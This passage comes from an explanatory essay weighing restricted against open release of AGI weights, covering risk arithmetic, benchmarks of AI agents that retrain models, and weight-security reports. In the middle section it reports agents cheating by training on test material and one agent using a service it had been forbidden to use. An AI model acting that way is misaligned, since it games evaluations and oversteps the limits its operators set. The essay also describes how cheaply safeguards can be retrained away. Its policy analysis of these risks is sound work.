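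The formula also gives every actor the same chance of retraining the AGI dangerously, which is unrealistic. If 999 actors would never do so and one certainly would, the average chance is still 0.1%, but a dangerous case is certain. When weights are public, the actors include the most determined person in the world, so the good intentions of the average person are not very reassuring.

On the other hand, one dangerous case need not be a catastrophe. The altered AGI might run on too few chips to achieve much, fail at its task or get caught. If one case in a hundred led to catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe with 1,000 independent actors would be about 1%. When the numbers are small, that chance is close to

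n × p × q

where p is each actor's chance of dangerous retraining and q is the chance that a dangerous case becomes a catastrophe. Restricting access lowers n, safeguards that survive retraining lower p, and defences such as vaccines and secure software lower q.

### AI agents that train models

Retraining takes some skill, which currently keeps p low for many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But AI agents increasingly supply that skill.

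*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can train other models. Each agent had 10 hours and one high-end chip to raise a base model's score on a test. It had to find data on the web, write the training code and submit the trained model. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 per run.

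*TrainExplorer* (2026), from a team at several Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports later scores on the same benchmark. Its own system gives an agent a library of more than 300 research papers on training and has the agent change one part of the process at a time, to isolate which changes help.

| Who trained the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 |
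| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

Scores in the lower part of this scale are easier to reach than they look. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1 with no training. Rank's team expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions. The agents also trained a separate specialist model for each test, whereas a developer's model has to handle many kinds of task. This helps explain why one agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

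A larger experiment removed that advantage. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight chips each and told them in one sentence to raise a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's average score on six tasks as high as possible. The agents could use public data but no outside model as a teacher, and people gave them no research advice. After 104 hours, the model's score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, the two models scored 48.2 and 47.9, respectively. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the agents roughly matched Alibaba's professionals. The campaign cost about $11,800, 9% of it for the agents.

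The result has limits. It comes from one campaign on a small model, and Alibaba's best reasoning version still scored 80.5 on the first set. Stronger models had also generated much of the public data, so the agents benefited from other developers' work.

Agents still seem to need a person to tell them when to change strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents almost never abandon a failing approach. Only 2.1% of successive training attempts changed the strategy. In a further experiment, an agent advised by a second AI system followed all 22 suggestions about details but none of the 21 suggestions to try a different method. When a person told the agent to switch halfway through, its final score was up to 17 points higher than when it carried on alone. The researchers call agents reliable at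 the engineering, which seems generous, since they could not verify that any training had started in about a third of the runs.

Better tools also make up for a weaker agent. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made commands for preparing data, training and testing, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 12.1 to 19.6.

A person who wants to retrain a small model still benefits from knowing when to change approach, but no longer has to write the code. Zhou and colleagues expect that anyone who can automatically score the behaviour they want, and can pay for the agents and chips, will be able to have a model trained for it. An AGI would probably have far more than 4 billion weights, so each round of training would cost more. But weakening a finished model's safeguards takes much less training than turning a base model into a useful assistant, and an AGI should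 be at least as good an engineer as today's agents, so a lack of skill would stop few people.

The developer of a closed agent can have it refuse suspicious training jobs. That won't help much if open-weight agents are equally good, and the best score in the table comes from a system that runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

Agents also make careless retraining easier. In the *Athanor* experiment, they checked the format and length of their training data but rarely whether the answers were correct. Subtly wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned in OpenAI's experiments. Some of Rank's agents cheated. The judging system flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs for training on test material or something close to it. Another agent noted that it must not use a certain paid service to create data, then used it anyway after hours of failure, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.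 Neither study tested whether the finished models refused harmful requests. Someone who left the whole job to an agent could receive a model with an excellent score without knowing what else had changed.

### The case for restricting access

If retraining becomes this easy, the most direct protection is to keep an AGI's weights away from most people. According to RAND's report, security should concentrate on the weights because they combine the results of a developer's data, computing power and research in one file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who stole its weights would need only a description of its structure and computers to run it, and they might be able to work out the structure from the weights.

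RAND also considers weights easier to protect than most other secrets. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. If a company limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than two days, which would give staff some time to notice. A training method, by contrast, may be short enough for an engineer to remember.

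The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. RAND concluded that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate protection would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. Some models had already leaked. Besides Meta's first Llama model, RAND cites one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024.

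Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a broader plan in 2025 to track advanced chips and keep them from malicious actors, secure the weights of models that could cause mass harm, and build safeguards into the models. They propose managing rivalry between great powers through deterrence, in which each state expects the others to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI.

The best argument for restriction is that it can be reversed. A developer can keep an AGI closed for a year and publish it later if the dangers turn out to be small, but it can't withdraw one it has already published. Waiting is considerably valuable because so little is known about p and q. Restriction also does the most good when a single case could be a catastrophe, because it avoids the need for defences that work perfectly after release.

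Advocates of AI controls often compare AI to nuclear weapons, but AI has no exact equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that bombs need and governments can track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only to a degree. Even that partial enforcement depended on tracking uranium. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running or fine-tuning one takes far fewer. Because nobody can monitor models that run on local hardware, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough.

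Restriction would also need broad international support, since one country could publish what the others kept secret. Countries may find it easier to agree to keep AGI from terrorists than to limit each other's armies. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue on whether their countries could cooperate on keeping AI from such groups.

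### The case for wide release

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and one of the researchers who proposed the self-directed learning system described earlier, has long argued for open models. He expects people to eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be dangerous for democracy if a few companies controlled them all. He also expects AI to advance gradually, with many groups reaching similar levels, so that no single system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest. If someone builds or retrains a harmful system, he expects more numerous and better-funded good systems to stop it, much as police deal with criminals.

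This argument fits the formula n × p × q. Releasing an AGI raises n, but it lowers q if it also gives every hospital, bank and software company a capable defender. If there are ten times as many actors, but each dangerous case is a tenth as likely to become a catastrophe, the total risk is unchanged and everyone also gets the benefits of the AGI.

Openness also makes faults easier to find, as the companies that defended open weights in July 2026 pointed out. Casper and colleagues count decentralised power among the benefits of openness, and also mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outsiders who could examine an AGI's weights might discover a flaw that its developer had missed or concealed.

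But many copies of one AGI would not provide many independent checks. Zhou's four agents were copies of the same model, and within the first hour all four had picked the same collection of data as their main source without comparing it with another. All four also failed to check the answers properly. If an altered AGI exploited a blind spot it inherited from the original, a million unaltered copies might share that blind spot. Widespread release is a better safeguard if several groups build different systems than if everyone downloads the same one.

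### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists kill on a large scale. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that permanently restricting it would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom.

Toner distinguishes between the frontier, meaning the best system at any moment, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Staying at the frontier gets more expensive every year, so a government can hope to track the few organisations that manage it, but reaching a fixed capability gets cheaper. She says that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would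 start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Better methods account for part of this decline. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), states that they halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If an AGI cost $1 billion to train and that rate continued, the same result would cost $125 million after two years, about $16 million after four and $2 million after six. Cheaper chips would speed up the decline, and a shortage of new ideas would slow it. A rate measured on older language models also might not apply to an AGI.

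Securing the original weights does not stop other people from training their own version. To prevent that, a government would also have to keep the methods secret, which is harder because researchers remember them and may reveal them in conversation. Brass-Gershovich's team found 44 ways for such knowledge to leak. The strictest protection they describe includes isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, and may require government help.

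Toner therefore treats the period before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure companies improve their security and using the best AI models to work on defensive software. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urges adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

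A big advantage of these measures is that they work no matter how the attacker obtained the AI. A DNA company that screens its orders doesn't need to know whether a customer used a stolen AGI, a published one or none at all.

Toner supports measures that lengthen the buffer, including a delay between a closed release and an open one, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. She has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds and concerns what should happen when the delay ends.

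Toner's argument fits an AGI less well than a single dangerous skill, because an AGI would bring many new capabilities at once and the world would have to prepare for all of them together. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. She also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Her argument therefore covers a hostile retrainer who uses an obedient AGI, but not a careless one who produces an AGI with goals of its own.

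### Where the disagreement lies

The most important question is probably whether AGI would help attackers or defenders more. As in today's dispute over open weights, the answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology. Defenders would have AGI too, probably earlier and with more chips, and could use thousands of copies to find software flaws. But a hospital may run old equipment for years without installing the fixes, and defenders would have to persuade many such institutions to act, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Evidence that an AGI had made whole systems harder to attack, and not only found their weaknesses, would strengthen the case for release.

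The length of the delay before anyone can retrain an AGI matters to everyone except those who would release one at once. Open-weight models are now roughly six to twelve months behind closed ones, which is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to rebuild a country's defences against disease. If a developer kept an AGI closed for five years, it could do much of the preparation. If agents that train models helped competitors catch up in a few months, keeping an AGI closed would give little time to prepare, and governments would need to start before one existed.

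The remaining dispute is about power. Restriction reduces the number of actors but leaves governments and very large companies, which could do the most with an AGI retrained for their own ends. The calculation gives ten actors a 1% chance of a dangerous case per year and counts a hobbyist the same as an army. If only a few organisations had AGI, outsiders might also be unable to tell if one of them had altered it. People who worry more about tyranny than terrorism can therefore accept all the evidence about retraining and still oppose restriction.

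Publishing the weights would not distribute power evenly, however, because some people would have far more chips than others. Computing accounted for more than 90% of the *Athanor* campaign's cost. Toner notes that the largest clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so a person with eight could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that a leading company could. This gap would protect the public from a lone hostile retrainer whenever the outcome depended on how many copies each side could run. It would help little against a new virus, because a few copies might be enough to design one.
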